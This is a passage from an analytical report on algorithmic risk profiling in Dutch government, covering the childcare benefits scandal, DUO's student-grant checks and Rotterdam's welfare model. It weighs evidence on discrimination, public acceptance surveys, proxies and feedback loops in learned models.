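Statistics Netherlands (CBS) published figures in June 2022 on 10,265 families whom the state had recognised as victims. About 70% had a migration background. Compared with Dutch people without a migration background, Caribbean Dutch people were 32 times as likely to be victims, Surinamese Dutch people 22 times, Turkish Dutch people 8 times and Moroccan Dutch people 6 times. A fifth of the households were on social assistance when the affair first affected them, and two thirds already had more debts than assets. When the member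 of parliament Azarkan put the figures to the government, state secretary Van Rij replied that nobody had analysed why some backgrounds were more common than others (Azarkan and Van Rij, *Vragen van het lid Azarkan (DENK) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën*, 2022).

The model's nationality indicator does not easily explain the order of these groups. Caribbean Dutch people are Dutch citizens, and most Surinamese Dutch people have only Dutch nationality, so the indicator counted them as Dutch. Other inputs, such as low income, the lack of a partner or a recently issued citizen service number, could still have raised their scores. The CAF investigations are another likely cause. Van Rij confirmed that several concerned childminder agencies whose owners or customers had one of these backgrounds.

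CBS's *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (November 2022) reported that about one in three victims was of Dutch origin, and that victims were more often single parents and had lower household incomes than other recipients. Like the selection figures, these numbers do not separate the effect of origin from the effects of income or family type.

Victim status is also a crude measure of harm. Parents qualified for the €30,000 only if they applied and had wrongly lost or repaid at least €1,500 between 2005 and 2019. CBS knew who qualified but not how much they had lost, so a parent who had to repay €1,500 counted the same as one who had to repay €50,000. Some of those recognised may not have been victims. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), seven people closely involved in the assessments told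 the newspaper NRC that the state had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, which would be almost half of all those recognised.

The error would make any count of victims much too high, but it does not necessarily distort the figures on origin. In 2022, 29% of the victims whose files had been fully reviewed were of Dutch origin, compared with 32% of the other victims, so the quicker assessment seems to have made little difference to the mix of origins.

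CBS mainly wanted to find out whether the affair had led to more child protection measures, in which a court limits or ends parents' authority. It studied just under 5,000 victims who were first harmed between 2012 and 2018. Even before the harm, their families had faced such measures more often than other recipients' families. CBS then matched them with families of similar background who had not become victims, and found no evidence that the affair had raised the average chance of a measure.

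This weakens the claim in *AI Debris* that the scandal caused more than 1,600 removals of children. The removals happened in victims' families, but that alone does not show what caused them. However, CBS could not test removals separately, and it stressed that the lack of a visible average effect does not rule out that the debt was decisive for individual families.

### Surnames and the high-benefit rule

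The government drew a more reassuring conclusion from a recent study of the high-benefit rule. State secretary Eerenberg reported the study to parliament on 7 December 2026 in the letter *Onderzoek HotHor bias* (2026). According to van Arendonk's news report *Onderzoek* (2026), the researchers examined 1,400 files that the office had selected for an extra check. They inferred a Turkish or Moroccan background from surnames to include people born in the Netherlands to immigrant families, many of whom the Human Rights Institute's grouping had missed.

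The researchers also wanted to cover Surinamese and Antillean families, but found their surnames too similar to Dutch ones. The study therefore leaves out two of the groups most overrepresented among the victims. It examines what happened to files after selection, so it also cannot refute the Institute's finding that the rule selected parents of foreign descent more often.

Families with a Turkish or Moroccan background faced more additional checks than others. The researchers said this could be because the information needed to set the benefit was missing more often, and because more of these parents were self-employed, with incomes that varied. The cause remained partly unknown. Eerenberg saw no sign of discrimination, but called the differences undesirable and promised to look for ways to prevent them.

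The 2022 study had left it to the office to prove explanations of this kind and to justify the practice. Eerenberg started from the same kind of difference but instead accepted two explanations as possible and concluded that nothing pointed to discrimination. That conclusion is reasonable for direct discrimination, if officials were responding to gaps in the file and not to the name on it, but it does not settle whether there was indirect discrimination. Even if self-employment explained the whole difference, the office would still have to show that its extra checks on self-employed parents were necessary and proportionate.

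A surname analysis at another agency drew a sharper response two months earlier. In *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, Gore-Langton (2026) reported that the fraud unit of the employee insurance agency UWV fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily, according to an internal analysis. The social affairs minister demanded a thorough investigation. UWV replied that the data and method were not good enough to support conclusions (Dagblad010, *Vijlbrief*, 2026) and that it was waiting for a broader study.

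### How much harm the algorithm caused

The first argument for treating the model as a minor cause is that it selected only a minority of the recognised victims. According to Van Rij, 4,477 of the 74,288 people the model had selected were recognised victims as of September 2022. The state had recognised more than 25,000 victims by that July, so the model had selected at most about 18% of them. The 2024 study gives a later count of about 5,500 victims among just over 80,000 people selected.

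These counts may be too low. In every outcome group in the study's sample, at least 26% of the childcare files belonged to a victim. At that rate, 26,000 applications would include about 6,800 victims' files from childcare alone. Repeat selections and later recognitions may explain some of the discrepancy. But even if the true number were 11,000, three quarters of the recognised victims would have come under review in some other way.

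In *'Toeslagenschandaal' en 'DUO-debacle'* (2024), Jan-Peter Loof, who chaired the Institute's panel in its first three rulings on the affair, agrees with Amnesty that the nationality indicator was ethnic profiling. But he argues that parents' financial ruin had a separate cause, the merciless recovery of advances that the office had already paid. The model checked applications before payment, so it prevented parents from receiving too large an advance.

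This is a good argument for new applications, where an early check can save a parent from a later debt. It is less convincing for changes to an existing benefit, because the office had already paid part of the year's money and could reclaim it. The 3,085 intent labels also weaken the argument, since the office gave that label only to people who owed it money. Some of those debts, however, may have had nothing to do with the model's selection. The ministry wrote in December 2021 that people with the highest scores had a greater chance of a large correction, because officials applied the rules too strictly.

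Investigators also disagree about the scores that officials passed on for other work. The accountancy firm PwC concluded in June 2023 that using the scores in joint projects with other bodies had not directly led to corrections or to benefits being stopped. But a second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in February 2024, concluded that the use of the model had led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation.

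Straub and colleagues define normative divergence as covering the whole government system and its consequences, so the concept still applies if the model was only a minor cause of the harm. The benefits office used the model when a check could cost a parent a year's benefit, so it cannot defend the selection rule as if a check were merely a request for paperwork.

An invented example shows why the harm cannot simply be divided between the model and the law. Two groups each have 10,000 parents, and every parent has left €80 unpaid, as in the earlier example. The office checks 269 parents in group A and 33 in group B, matching the model's 2014 rates for parents of foreign and Dutch descent.

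| | Debts in group A | Debts in group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal selection, full recovery | €3,098,880 | €380,160 | €2,718,720 |
| Unequal selection, recovery of the real overpayment | €20,659 | €2,534 | €18,125 |
| Equal selection (151 parents each), full recovery | €1,739,520 | €1,739,520 | €0 |

Milder recovery removes more than 99% of the difference between the groups, and equal selection removes all of it. The two percentages add up to almost 200% because the effects of selection and the recovery rules multiply. Selection determined who was exposed to the harsh rules, and the rules determined how much they had to repay. Only milder recovery also reduces the total debt.

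The minor-cause argument is therefore right about the number of victims, but wrong if it implies that unequal selection did little harm to the people selected. The whole-system reply also has a drawback, because auditors who examine only the consequences cannot tell which part of the system to repair. If the office had replaced the model with an officials' list of the same people, the consequences would have been identical.

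### What the group figures prove about one parent

The Institute has had to apply its group figures to individual parents. By November 2024 it had published six rulings, which state secretary Achahbar discussed in Heite and Achahbar's *Vragen van het lid Heite (Nieuw Sociaal Contract)* (2024). In all six, the Institute found prohibited indirect discrimination by race but no direct discrimination.

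According to Loof, the office had selected the parents in the first four cases by neutral criteria. Two of the checks followed signals of fraud by the owners or managers of the childcare provider. The presumption from the 2022 study meant that the office had to justify its practice. The Institute accepted that combating fraud was a legitimate aim and that selecting people for checks was justified. In one case it reasoned that selection had only obliged the mother to supply information, and that checks on her benefit for 2010 and 2011 had not led the office to stop the benefit. The office failed the proportionality test because it had not considered how its harsh response to any breach would affect parents.

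These findings match the multiplication in the example. The Institute attributed the disproportionate harm to the recovery policy, but the policy was discriminatory only because it affected parents of foreign descent more often. The rulings do not show that the risk model was non-discriminatory, since none of these four cases depended on its nationality indicator.

A larger gap between groups is stronger evidence about any one person. If the model had selected parents of foreign descent at the same rate as parents of Dutch descent in 2014, about 88% of the parents of foreign descent it selected would have avoided its check. For checks on the final award in 2018, the figure is 16%, so most of those parents would have faced a check anyway. Neither percentage shows which parents would have avoided a check, and income may explain part of each gap. The presumption is still the same in both cases,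 because a complainant does not have to prove that she would have avoided the check if she had been of Dutch descent.

The Institute has since extended the presumption beyond the data, to years other than 2014 and 2018 and to people with a foreign surname or a child of non-Dutch descent. The extension is plausible because officials could see these people's names, but the 2022 study classified some of them as being of Dutch descent, so its odds ratios do not measure how often the office selected them.

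The government has largely stopped contesting these claims. In the sixth case, decided on 23 September 2024, the office admitted indirect discrimination in its written defence and contested only the claim of direct discrimination. Achahbar expected such admissions to become more common. They considerably help parents who could never have obtained the office's data, but they also mean that a ruling in a parent's favour provides little evidence about whether her descent affected the handling of her own file.

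## Measuring what affected people and the public find acceptable

Normative divergence also depends on what affected people find acceptable, and in the Dutch case opinion seems to have reversed within eight years. Around 2013, the press and parliament demanded tougher action on benefit fraud. In January 2021, the cabinet resigned over the enforcement that followed. An auditor who used public opinion as the standard would need to know whether people's norms had changed or whether they had only learned new facts.

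### The demand for tougher enforcement

According to Blokker, in *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal*, a media storm over the Bulgarian fraud in 2013 was an important trigger of the strict policy on childcare benefit. The same affair was one of the office's reasons for including nationality in the risk model's original design. The nationality indicator might have scored well against what the public demanded in 2013, but only because that demand had helped to produce it.

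A media storm is weak evidence of what most people think, since editors choose what to cover and politicians respond to the coverage. This coverage was also about organised fraud. Someone could support action against fraud gangs in 2013 and, without changing their values, be appalled in 2021 by the debts of parents who had made a small mistake. The reversal therefore does not prove that norms changed, and much of it may have come from people learning whom the enforcement had hit.

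### What a survey in 2014 would have measured

A polling firm could have asked parents in 2014 whether the government should act more firmly against benefit fraud. It could also have asked whether a parent who had left €80 unpaid should repay €11,520, or whether applicants without Dutch nationality should face extra checks because staff thought these applicants made more mistakes. Parents would probably have supported firmer action far more readily than the €11,520 repayment. Their answer on nationality is harder to guess. All three questions concern the same enforcement policy, and a newspaper could have reported the answer to any of them as the public's view of it.

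Parents could not have given an opinion of the risk model in their answers, because they did not know it existed. Many would not have known the word "algorithm" either. The accountancy and consulting firm KPMG has surveyed Dutch attitudes to algorithms since 2019, when 46% of respondents knew the term. By December 2024, 84% did, according to KPMG's *Algoritme vertrouwensmonitor 2024* (2025).

People can know the term "AI" without knowing where governments use it. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) describes a November 2024 survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies. Of those surveyed, 93% had heard of driverless cars, but only 18% knew that AI was used in assessing welfare benefits.

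The pollster could have explained the model first. Organisers of a UK project did something similar in workshops on Magic Notes, a tool that transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Think Digital Partners, 2025) reports that 74% of participants thought the benefits outweighed the risks after discussing the tool. Only 13% had been satisfied with current social care processes at the start, but that was a different question, so comparing the two figures does not show whether participants changed their minds.

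In 2014, however, only the benefits office could have explained the model to respondents, and it described the model as error prevention. Nobody could have told them that parents of foreign descent had eight times the odds of selection, because the Human Rights Institute did not calculate that until 2022. Even the deputy ombudsman, after hearing the office's explanation in 2013, did not consider the risk rules discriminatory in design, and parents given the same explanation might have agreed.

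An entry for perceptions in the profile of gaps therefore needs to record when the practice took place, when respondents answered and what the pollster told them.

### Recent surveys and their wording

KPMG carried out its two latest surveys with the polling firm Ipsos I&O. The second is the *AI vertrouwensmonitor 2025* (2025). The questions below are translated and shortened.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Question | Result |
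|---|---|---|---|
| 9–13 December 2024 | 1,006 Dutch people | Would you entrust the decision to stop a benefit to an algorithm? | 16% yes, 69% no |
| 9–13 December 2024 | The same | Do you trust the government's use of algorithms? | 17% yes |
| 9–13 December 2024 | The same | Is the government transparent and fair about its use of algorithms? | 37% yes |
| 7–15 October 2025 | 1,013 Dutch people aged 18 to 75 who knew the term "AI" | Would you entrust the decision to stop a benefit, for example because of fraud, entirely to AI? | 7% yes |
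| 7–15 October 2025 | The same | Do you trust the government to use AI responsibly? | 38% yes, 53% no |

We cannot conclude that support for automated benefit decisions more than halved within a year, because both the question and the group surveyed changed. KPMG replaced "algorithm" with "AI", added "entirely" and gave fraud as an example. It also excluded people who did not know the term "AI", who made up 11% of the people it approached but 39% of those with the least education. Depending on how they would have answered, the figure for everyone could be anywhere from 6% to 17%, so their exclusion alone could account for the difference.

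Question wording also affects results within a single survey, so an agency could choose which figure to put in its annual report. In December 2024, the share of people who thought the government was transparent and fair about algorithms was more than twice the share who trusted its use of them.

Even if perfectly worded, KPMG's benefit question would not measure whether people accept the Dutch model, because officials always made the decision to stop a benefit. More than 80% of respondents in 2025 wanted a human to remain involved in decisions by AI, and the childcare system would have met that condition. People may object to a machine that stops payments but accept one that picks files for an official to read. They may also object to the second kind once they learn that the office withheld payment during the review.

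KPMG, which advises organisations on responsible AI, treats higher trust as a goal. Trust is useful to an auditor only alongside evidence about how the system behaves. If 90% of parents had trusted the risk model in 2014, the scandal would have been worse, because they would have had less reason to question the model.

Opinion also depends on what a system is for. In an earlier wave of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, people were particularly positive about using AI to identify who needs financial support, but averse to using it to predict who would fail to repay a loan. Both uses could rely on the same data about income and debts.

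### Complaints, objections and the parliamentary inquiry

Complaints come from people who have experienced the system, so they avoid some of the problems of hypothetical survey questions, but they are a poor measure of how many people find the system acceptable. Among the 600 sampled childcare files that the risk model had selected, parents had objected or asked for a revision in 67, or 11%. In 200 of the files, the benefit had stayed the same or gone up, so the parents had nothing to object to. Without those files, the rate was at most 17%.

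The other 83% did not challenge their treatment, but this does not show that they accepted it. Of the 67 challenges, 46 succeeded, which suggests that at least some parents who did not challenge also had a good case. In *The Digital Welfare State*, a 2026 dissertation on welfare in Rotterdam, Kersing reviews earlier research in which benefit recipients often did not know that municipalities were using their data, and lacked the knowledge and resources to challenge decisions.

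People are especially unlikely to complain about unequal selection. A parent could see that her payment had stopped, but not that the model selected one group far more often than another. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system. Individuals usually acted when the harm was tangible and clearly theirs, while public-interest groups stepped in when it was spread out or hard to attribute. The cases were well documented and mostly prominent, so they show how challenges unfold but not how often people make them.

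The timing of the Dutch complaints supports this. The several dozen discrimination complaints that prompted the Human Rights Institute's study began arriving in December 2020, the month the parliamentary inquiry reported. The model had last run more than a year earlier. A graph of complaints by year would therefore show almost no divergence while the model was running and a great deal after it stopped. In February 2025, a motion in parliament asked the government to tell people when automated risk selection had preceded a decision about them, and how to object (Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, 2025). Such notices would make complaint figures more informative, though the figures would jump in the first year even if the system stayed the same.

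Unlike parents and pollsters, the inquiry could examine the policy with knowledge of its results. But its members were politicians judging laws that parliament had passed, and they did not set out to measure how many parents found each practice unacceptable. Their report is better evidence of why the enforcement was wrong than of what people thought of it at the time.

### A panel on welfare profiling

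In structured deliberation, a small group receives time and information before giving its judgment. The Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit used this method to assess a model that Rotterdam had used between 2017 and 2021 to select welfare recipients for re-examination. Journalists had obtained the model's documentation through freedom-of-information requests. Algorithm Audit's panel met in Rotterdam on 30 June 2023 and published its advice that November (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, 2023).

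The five members were a researcher at the Rotterdam ombudsman's office, the ombudsman for the Amsterdam region, an alderman from Tilburg, and two academics specialising in law or governance and digital technology. They concluded that municipalities may use algorithmic profiling under strict conditions, but that Rotterdam's learning method was too complex to explain to the people it selected. They accepted six of the 17 input variables and rejected the other eleven.

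| Input | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing an appointment without notice | Accepted | It has a reasonable connection with the purpose of the check |
| Age | Accepted | Nobody can change it, but there can be good grounds for using it, such as exempting pensioners |
| Postcode, low literacy | Rejected | Both are proxies for descent, among other things |
| Assertiveness, professional appearance | Rejected | Officials' scores are subjective, even with a protocol |
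| Sector of work experience | Rejected | The job market changes, so one year's data may mislead the next |
| ADHD, visits to a psychologist | Rejected | The law may forbid the use of mental health data |

The panel also accepted reminders to supply information, participation in a work programme, living with a partner or housemates, and the rule that lowers benefits for people who share a home. It rejected gender, number of children, and the type of contact with the municipality and the reason for it.

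These verdicts apply to re-examination as a strict check, which recipients find stressful. If its purpose were to help people correct their applications, the panel would allow more inputs. A municipality could then use low literacy, for instance, to identify people who needed help with a form. This agrees with the British survey finding about purpose. But the panel wanted a real change in how officials treat mistakes, so rewording the letters would not be enough.

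Judging inputs one by one is seriously limited because it doesn't show how a model affects different groups. The panel accepted age, which seems harmless alone, but in the childcare model it could reveal who had immigrated as an adult when combined with how long ago a person's citizen service number was issued. The panel also accepted partner status, but the parents the childcare model selected were far less likely to live with a partner than other recipients. A panel would need selection rates by group, as well as a list of variables, to know what it was approving.

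The advice also cannot substitute for the views of recipients. Algorithm Audit consulted citizens about their experiences beforehand, but the list of panel members includes nobody identified as a benefit recipient. The members issued a joint judgment without recording individual positions, so readers cannot tell whether they disagreed. Kersing quotes Mrs Ceylan, one of five recipients who spoke to a Rotterdam council committee in December 2021. She wanted citizens to be able to see everything the city knew about them, and called for both the home visits and the digital checks to stop. The panel's conditional approval might have been different if she had been a member, although one speaker does not represent all recipients either.

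Deliberation also depends on an accurate description of the system. *Reexamining benefit recipients*, the Municipality of Rotterdam's entry in the public algorithm register, states that the algorithm did not process information such as age or health status. The panel's list, however, includes age, ADHD and visits to a psychologist. The two descriptions may concern different versions, but a panel that had relied on the register would have assessed a much less intrusive model.

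### When a majority approves of unfair treatment

A more basic objection is that a majority may approve of treating a minority unfairly, even in a perfect survey of fully informed people. Suppose that in 2018, 70% of parents of Dutch descent and 10% of parents of foreign descent had approved of selection by nationality. The second group made up about 15% of recipients, so overall approval would have been 61%. A scale based on majority opinion would rate the practice as acceptable because the people it disadvantaged were a minority.

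In the Dutch surveys, most respondents reject automated decisions on benefits. But *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) found that welfare claimants were more averse to AI in welfare than other people, regardless of how the system traded speed against accuracy. Claimants had some insight into non-claimants' preferences, but non-claimants had no insight into claimants' preferences. A general survey can therefore misrepresent what claimants want even if every respondent tries to consider their interests.

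One response is to give more weight to the people who bear the burden. If each parent in the example is weighted by their group's chance of being selected by the risk model in 2018, the two groups have roughly equal influence and approval falls to about 40%. Selection for checks on the final award was much less unequal, so the same method gives parents of foreign descent only about 18% of the weight and barely changes the result, with approval still at 59%. Weighting therefore protects a minority only when selection is very unequal. The people who bear the heaviest burden also include some who committed fraud and would object to any effective check.

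Reporting each group's view separately avoids the choice of weights. The profile would show both the 70% and the 10%, so the 10% could not be hidden in an average. Separate reporting requires much larger or more targeted samples. The roughly 102,000 recipients of foreign descent in 2018 were under 1% of Dutch adults, so a national survey of 1,000 people would include about seven of them. A margin of error of five percentage points requires nearly 400 respondents from the group. Groups are also divided internally. For example, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) found that political orientation shapes how people in Britain see AI. Officials and developers also need separate entries, since Straub and colleagues count them as affected parties.

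Separate figures still do not determine what an agency may do. The remaining reply is that rights set a limit on this, however many people approve. *Principes voor profilering*, a set of Dutch principles for government profiling, opens with the constitution's ban on discrimination. On this view, the gap for an unlawful use of nationality stays at 1 whether 5% or 95% of parents approve.

This is the best answer to the objection, but it depends on people agreeing what the rights are. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, while the Rotterdam panel would allow it under conditions. Amsterdam's attempt to build an unbiased welfare fraud model did not settle this disagreement. Courts can also read rights too narrowly, as the highest administrative court did when it upheld full recovery until October 2019.

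For that reason, approval and rejection should be treated differently. A legal breach should still count as a breach even if a majority approves of the practice. Widespread rejection by the people who bear the burden should prompt a review of a practice, even if the courts have upheld it. That rejection should not count as proof of a breach, because people may also reject a fair rule that costs them money.

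### The entries the Dutch record can fill

The Dutch record includes some data on conduct related to acceptance, namely how many sampled parents objected, how many of them succeeded, and when discrimination complaints reached the Human Rights Institute. KPMG's series adds general attitudes to algorithms from 2019, the last year the model ran. None of this measures what the parents exposed to the risk model thought of it at the time. The Algorithm Audit panel judged a different model, the one Rotterdam used for welfare checks.

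The entries for parents' views of the model from 2013 to 2019 therefore have to stay blank. Filling them with the political mood of 2013 would make the model look acceptable to parents nobody had asked. The outrage of 2021 can't be used either, because parents in 2014 had never heard of the model and so had no opinion of it.

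## Fixed rules and learned models compared

The benefits office's risk model, which took its weights from past cases, selected people unequally. Officials can produce a similar result without machine learning by using a short list of criteria that anyone can read, as the student finance agency DUO did from 2012 to 2023.

### Three criteria for a home visit

Dutch students receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents, and some register at another address while still living at home. According to Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study for DUO, the agency and its partners chose their criteria from experience, common sense and a manual search for patterns in lists of students. They settled on type of education, age and distance to the parents' address, which DUO combined in a formula:

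risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 depends on education. It is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for universities of applied sciences and 0.8 for research universities. R2 comes from a table of ages and distances, in which young students living near their parents generally score highest. R3 can add points if the student's age in DUO's records does not match the population register. If R2 is 50 and R3 is 0, a student at the lowest vocational levels scores 60, while a research university student of the same age who lives the same distance from their parents scores 40.

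An official then went through the list for each region, roughly from the highest score down, and picked students for a home visit. Officials had work instructions to look for students registered near their parents, so distance affected both the risk score and the selection. In 2014, students in the same postcode area as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit.

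DUO's process was effective at finding misuse, which it found in 38.9% of the cases it selected in 2014, compared with 3.6% in a random sample. The evidence for the individual criteria was much weaker. In random samples from 2014 and 2017, Algorithm Audit found a consistent link with misuse for some distances, but not for age or education. These samples contained only 387 and 293 students, with about 14 and 11 cases of misuse, so Algorithm Audit could easily have missed a real link. But DUO was responsible for justifying its criteria, and it had not collected enough data to do so.

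The criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court judgments. Algorithm Audit found no sign that members of parliament, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had used them to warn DUO of possible bias. After the childcare scandal, DUO checked the profile for direct discrimination and concluded there was none, but it does not seem to have considered indirect discrimination.

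### Students' origins at each step

DUO had no data on students' origins, so Statistics Netherlands later supplied group totals. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals to track how students born outside Europe, or with a parent born there, moved through the process.

| Step | Share with a non-European background, 2014 | Share with a non-European background, 2019 |
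|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 22.0% | about 39% |
| High risk score | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Selected for a check | 63.2% | 69.1% |
| Misuse recorded | 86.3% | 75.8% |

In 2014, students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high risk score, and 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check. Two of the three criteria, education level and distance from the parents' home, were proxies for this background. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of recipients at the lowest vocational levels but 13.2% at research universities. They were far more common among students living within a kilometre of their parents than among those living more than 50 kilometres away. Age had the opposite effect, because the profile gave younger students more points and these students were older on average, but this did not cancel out the effects of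 the other two criteria.

Officials widened the gap. Among students with a high score, they selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no indication that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate the cause. The work instructions may have contributed, for example by exempting student houses from visits. Officials could also see students' names.

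In the same data, roughly 60% of visits to students with a non-European background led to a finding of misuse, compared with roughly 17% for everyone else. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of recorded cases in the first group mostly to excessive checking. Excessive checking explains the number of cases but not the higher rate of findings, since checking a group more heavily would normally lead officials to less suspicious cases. The visited students in this group may have misused the grant more often, or DUO may have been quicker to record misuse against them. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, a few conversations with neighbours were sometimes enough evidence, and DUO lost one in four of the court cases that students brought. The random samples were too small to settle the question.

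Students with a non-European background were three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found no misuse.

### The verdict on a readable rule

In November 2024, the Data Protection Authority concluded that DUO's use of the profile was discriminatory and therefore unlawful. Computable reports that the Authority found no objective justification for the criteria and criticised DUO for never evaluating the algorithm. DUO had checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, partly based on the scores. The government set aside €61 million to refund fines and reclaimed grants to students with a migration background.

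The government pointed out to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that type of education is not a protected characteristic under the General Equal Treatment Act. It conceded that the criterion was still unjustified because its link with misuse was too weak. In *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024), Amnesty International objects that the checks also fell disproportionately on vocational students. An audit limited to protected groups would count that harm only where it overlapped with origin.

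Hoger Onderwijs en Studiefinanciering's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a letter from the education ministry to parliament, describes a ruling of 29 October 2024 in which a district court refused to let DUO use its evidence against a student. The court held that indirect discrimination in the selection process had made the evidence unlawful. In the first childcare rulings, by contrast, the Human Rights Institute accepted selection for checks and objected to the harsh consequences.

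### The high-benefit rule and the risk model

The benefits office's high-benefit rule and risk model allow a closer comparison, because the office ran both in the same years and on the same population. The model had a higher odds ratio by descent than the rule in both 2014 (8.39 against 5.60) and 2018 (5.74 against 3.52).

These figures do not show that learning from data made selection more unequal, because the model and the rule also used different inputs. The model had dozens, for years including nationality, while the rule used the size of the award. A fixed rule that gave foreign nationals extra points could have produced a larger gap than either. The two methods also affected each other's results, because the office left recently checked files out of the model's selection.

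The odds ratio also depends on how many people a system selects. If the scores of two groups follow bell curves of equal width, with one group's average half a standard deviation higher, the odds ratio changes even when the office changes only the cut-off.

| Selected in the lower-scoring group | Selected in the higher-scoring group | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 15.9% | 2.6 |
| 0.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

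A stricter cut-off increases the odds ratio even though it selects fewer people in both groups for a check. In 2018, the risk model selected only 0.16% of parents of Dutch descent, against 0.61% for the high-benefit rule. If the model's scores followed bell curves like these, selecting 0.61% would have lowered its odds ratio from 5.74 to about 4.6, closing roughly half the gap between the model and the rule. The same adjustment for 2014 lowers the model's odds ratio only from 8.39 to about 7.7, because the two methods selected more similar shares that year. The assumption about the curves is crude, but the adjustment shows why an auditor should compare systems at equal selection rates.

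Fixed rules and learned models can both have a movable cut-off. Staff capacity determined how far officials went down the risk model's ranking, and the capacity of outside investigators did the same for DUO's list. At either agency, a change in the budget could alter the measured gap even if the weights stayed the same.

To isolate the effect of learning, researchers would have to give officials and software the same inputs and past applications, have each set weights, and then have both select the same number of people. The Human Rights Institute's data do not allow that comparison.

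### When a proxy takes over from nationality

Fixed rules can contain proxies too, as DUO's did. Removing an input from a fixed rule set leaves the other weights unchanged, whereas retraining a learned model without that input can shift some of its weight to inputs that carry the same information.

Suppose again that 4% of applicants lack Dutch nationality, and that 10% of their applications contain an error, compared with 5% of applications from Dutch nationals. Suppose also that 60% of the foreign nationals and 5% of the Dutch nationals have a recently issued citizen service number, and that within each group the error rate is the same for people with recent and older numbers.

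When a model uses an applicant's nationality, also using the number does not improve its predictions. If the office removes nationality and retrains the model, a recent number raises the score, because 6.7% of applications with a recent number contain an error, compared with 5.1% of the others. If the office checks only the higher-scoring applicants, it selects 60% of foreign nationals and 5% of Dutch nationals, so foreign nationals are still 12 times as likely to be checked. A fixed rule that gave points for nationality but none for the number would stop distinguishing between the groups once nationality was removed.

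It is unclear how much this happened in the childcare model. If nationality no longer helped to predict errors when the office dropped it, there was little weight left to shift to other inputs. Those inputs may already have carried the same information.

### Who chose the weights

Nobody can reconstruct why DUO gave the lowest vocational levels a weight of 1.2 and research universities 0.8, although a person chose those weights and could in principle explain them. The agency based them on a 2010 data study of 934 students and kept no record of how it had chosen the students. If some groups were overrepresented in that sample, the profile may have carried the imbalance for more than a decade.

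DUO's simple rules were therefore closer to a learned model than they looked, because people had taken the weights from data, although they did so once and never updated them. The two differ in how many weights they have and how often those weights change. An official can defend or withdraw a factor of 1.2, but no official chose the thousands of small decisions in a large learned model. Officials still choose the model's inputs, training label and cut-off, and can reasonably be asked to justify them.

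### Labels made by past enforcement

A learned model also depends on what an agency has recorded. Suppose two groups each submit 10,000 applications, and 10% of each group's applications contain an error. Officials check 5% of group A's applications and 20% of group B's, choosing at random within each group. They find every error in the applications they check.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
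| Applications with an error | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications checked | 500 | 2,000 |
| Errors found | 50 | 200 |
| Recorded error rate if unchecked applications count as correct | 0.5% | 2% |
| Error rate among the randomly checked applications | 10% | 10% |

If the agency treats unchecked applications as correct, a model will learn that group B is four times as risky. If the agency then divides its next 2,500 checks in proportion to these recorded rates, it will again check 500 applications from group A and 2,000 from group B. It will find the same numbers of errors, so the new data will seem to confirm the old. This feedback loop can continue indefinitely even though the groups behave identically. The gap disappears if the model learns only from the randomly checked files.

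However, random checks do not correct biased judgments. If officials also marked 5% of group B's correct applications as incorrect, the random sample would show an error rate of 14.5% for group B. The extra 4.5 percentage points would come from the officials' errors.

The childcare model learned from applications that officials had reviewed, so it did not count unchecked ones as correct. But its earliest examples came mainly from files that someone had already singled out. The ministry reported that the effect of nationality shrank over the years. This could be because the early examples exaggerated the difference between nationality groups, or because the other inputs changed.

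A fixed rule can also send officials back to the same people year after year, but the rule changes only if someone decides to revise it. Routinely retraining a learned model on the results can strengthen the pattern without any such decision.

### Changes over time

Retraining limits how long an audit remains valid, because a finding about one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Rotterdam retrained its welfare model every year, and only 70% of the variables in the 2017–2018 version were still in the 2020–2021 version.

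A fixed rule set can also have this problem, because the population it is applied to can change. From 2015, new students in higher education no longer received the grant, so vocational students made up a growing share of recipients. DUO considered adapting its profile but did not. Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high risk score in 2014, but 0.9 times as likely by 2019.

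The profile had not become fairer, despite this apparent improvement. DUO did not know the parents' address for many students born outside Europe, so these students fell into a separate "unknown" risk category. Children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented in the high-risk group, and officials still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as those of Dutch origin. An auditor therefore has to repeat the measurement when the population changes, even if every weight stays the same.

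### Opening Rotterdam's welfare model

Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the 2020–2021 version of Rotterdam's welfare model, the code the city had used to build it, and training data the city had accidentally disclosed. The model ranked about 30,000 recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the rules, and the city typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 highest-scoring people it had not recently checked. The training label covered both deliberate and accidental violations.

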